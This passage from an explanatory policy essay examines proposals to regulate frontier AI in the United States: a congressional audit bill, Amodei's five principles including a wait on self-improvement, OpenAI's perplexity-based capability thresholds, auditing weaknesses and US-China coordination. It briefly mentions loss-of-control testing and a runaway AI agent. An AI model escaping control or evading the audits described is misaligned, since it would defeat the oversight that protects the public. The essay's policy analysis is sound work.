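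Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the most detailed draft in June. It would have given licensed auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems every six months. Its daily fines could have reached $365 million for a single violation lasting a year, a much stronger deterrent than the state laws provide. In return, for three years states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI systems. Both the audit rules and this freeze on state regulation would then have expired unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

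Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, so that it overrides only weaker state laws, expands incident reporting, and requires disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a much stricter bill, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

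The midterm elections made regulation more likely but not certain. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so they will need four Republicans. Trump prefers that companies police themselves, so a veto is a real possibility. To override it, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

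The state laws remain in force. A December 2025 executive order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous (Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws, but senators rejected one broad attempt 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

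### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five elements. Unlike the laws already passed, this one would let a regulator block training and internal use as well as release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) agree on the main points.

| Principle | What it would require |
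|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as on release; public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed third parties, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security; power to block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's at every frontier company, on the model of bank supervision |
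| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much more capable model to improve later frontier models |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds, set by an agency, that a model may not pass without matching safety and security |

The wait is a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule, and an agency could extend it. Safety work would probably be exempt. By the same arithmetic as for the 14-day rule, a company would lose 12 to 18 days of progress if its model speeds up research by 25%, and 30 to 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research. Because every frontier company in the country would have to wait, a careful company would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals by waiting.

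The limit would matter most if AI could build its own successors within days. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait four, however fast that process became. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be, so a single generation could still be a dangerous leap. A company might also train a series of models that each fall just short of "significantly more capable", so the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

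The fifth principle would limit how much ability can increase at each step. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because a developer can reach the same ability with less computing as its methods improve. But ability has to be predicted before a run starts, which is harder than counting computing power. An agency that waits for the finished model can block its use but can't prevent someone from stealing it in the meantime. Amodei proposes no specific thresholds.

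He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave existing liability law intact. A company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. This matters because a regulator will not foresee every danger, and a company shouldn't be able to escape liability just by showing that it followed the rules.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

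Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November relies on agreement between developers instead. Constantin reports that its first capability threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a few days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually appeared probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, its log-perplexity is

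*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have an *L* of zero. The middle column below converts OpenAI's figures into the average probability given to the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms. The abilities are those listed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

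| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI found at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known; Pachocki expects new abilities |

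A small improvement in a model's prediction score can come with a large change in what the model can do. The score is useful for setting limits because developers can track it throughout pretraining, before knowing which dangerous tasks to test for. But developers cannot tell from the score which abilities will appear, so somebody must still decide where to put the limit.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures exist for other developers. A company that trains on more code will probably score better on code even if its model is no better at other tasks.

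A second problem is that companies may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one company's software splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both 0.2. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

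Perplexity also misses progress after pretraining, since step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its score. Mint's *Explained* lists this weakness, and Pachocki acknowledges it. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being nearly three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

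A limit would also reverse companies' incentives. Developers may cheat to get good scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a developer approaching a limit would want a bad score, which is much easier to produce. An auditor could address both this problem and the differences between companies by running every developer's pretrained model on the same secret collection of recent texts, counting by character, and combining the result with tests of the finished model.

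OpenAI's plan could be challenged under competition law because it is an agreement between rivals not to build certain products. This is a bigger weakness than its choice of measure. Amodei's legislation would mostly avoid this problem, and a government could avoid it by setting thresholds itself, using the same measurements.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the September proposal part of an effort by incumbents to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1% of that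 level could cover smaller companies that pose little of the danger.

Amodei says the rules should apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Lawmakers can ensure this by covering only companies that exceed both a high capability threshold and a revenue threshold, much as the state laws combine revenue with computing power. Small competitors would then avoid the cost of permanent auditors, though a small company with a dangerous model would need separate treatment.

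There is also evidence for the opposite worry, that Anthropic wants too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the company is lobbying for minimal oversight whatever its essays argue, according to Diario TI. An Anthropic draft that became known in October would have overridden state laws, while the November essay opposes doing so in most areas. Comparing the essay with the bill text Anthropic's lobbyists give Congress would help show what the company supports.

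Hot Air also argues that the evaluators who would judge the industry come from the same movement as Anthropic's founders and depend on some of the same funders. The article makes many personal allegations with little support, but shared funding and friendships can bias even an honest auditor. The experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the company should assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. Amodei's proposal allows for both government evaluators and licensed private ones, and Congress could use the government evaluators to check the private ones.

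A regulator can make mistakes too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch and hardly considers who controls them (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June without giving details, which shows that the concern is realistic.

Even a good test will wrongly block many models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 are too dangerous to release, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It will block about 14 models, roughly two-thirds of them safe. So a first failed test should lead to a short hold and a deeper examination, not a ban. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for any block. It should include protections that would have helped Anthropic in June: written reasons, a deadline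 for the regulator and a quick appeal, with the dangerous details kept confidential.

A company can also meet the formal requirements without behaving safely. thezvi expects that companies could game risk reports and worries that mandatory tests might have no more force. Checking what the company does would help more than better wording, which won't remove this risk. An evaluator could attack the safeguards described in the report, compare computer logs with the declared waiting period, and interview staff the company did not choose. Penalties also have to apply to unsafe conduct, because a company fined only for missing documents can avoid the fines by producing them, even if it behaves unsafely.

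### Developers in China

An American law can't make a Chinese developer wait before training a model in China. Hot Air cites an index on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence that the two are equally capable, and the British and American government institutes had found a larger gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor on difficult cyber tasks. But Chinese developers are close enough for a long American delay to matter.

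How much progress a developer loses by waiting depends on how useful its new models are for research. Suppose an American company trains two frontier models a year and has to wait 90 days after each. If each model would double the speed of research, the company loses 90 days of progress a year. A six-month lead over Chinese developers would then last about two years if they kept their present pace. If each model would speed up research by only 25%, the same lead would last about five years. A company can therefore tolerate a wait at first, but it loses more progress as AI does more of the research.

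Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to slow China, namely controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. This approach depends on the controls working. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. The department did not move to close the remote-access loophole until 16 November. Congress was still considering tighter rules as part of the annual defence bill.

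A country can also regulate any model that companies offer inside its borders, as the EU does. This gives foreign developers that want customers there a reason to comply. It works less well for a developer that publishes its weights and has no local office or income to lose. In that case, the country has to rely on stronger defences against the attacks the developer's models make possible, or on agreement with the developer's own government.

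### Agreements between governments

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety but have not agreed to slow down. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue), with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in a footnote to his November essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country's companies may train.

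Neither the American nor the Chinese government looks ready for such a limit. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", in part because it combined cooperation on safety with export controls. This is a difficulty for Amodei's plan, because the controls that make an American delay feasible also make China less likely to join it.

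A binding agreement would need each side to detect a secret training run without learning how to copy the other's models. Inspectors could count advanced chips and check how much electricity large data centres use, but this would not reveal whether a company was using an existing model to design its successor. Partly for these reasons, domestic law may have to come first. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests starting with domestic law, although the organisation's earlier plan put international coordination ahead of serious domestic regulation. A country that already has embedded evaluators and reliable records could show others how inspection works.

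Britain, which holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, has proposed a compact on AI among the group's members. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could set common expectations for testing and incident reports even if the two won't sign a treaty. It is still a proposal, and G20 declarations are not usually enforceable in law.
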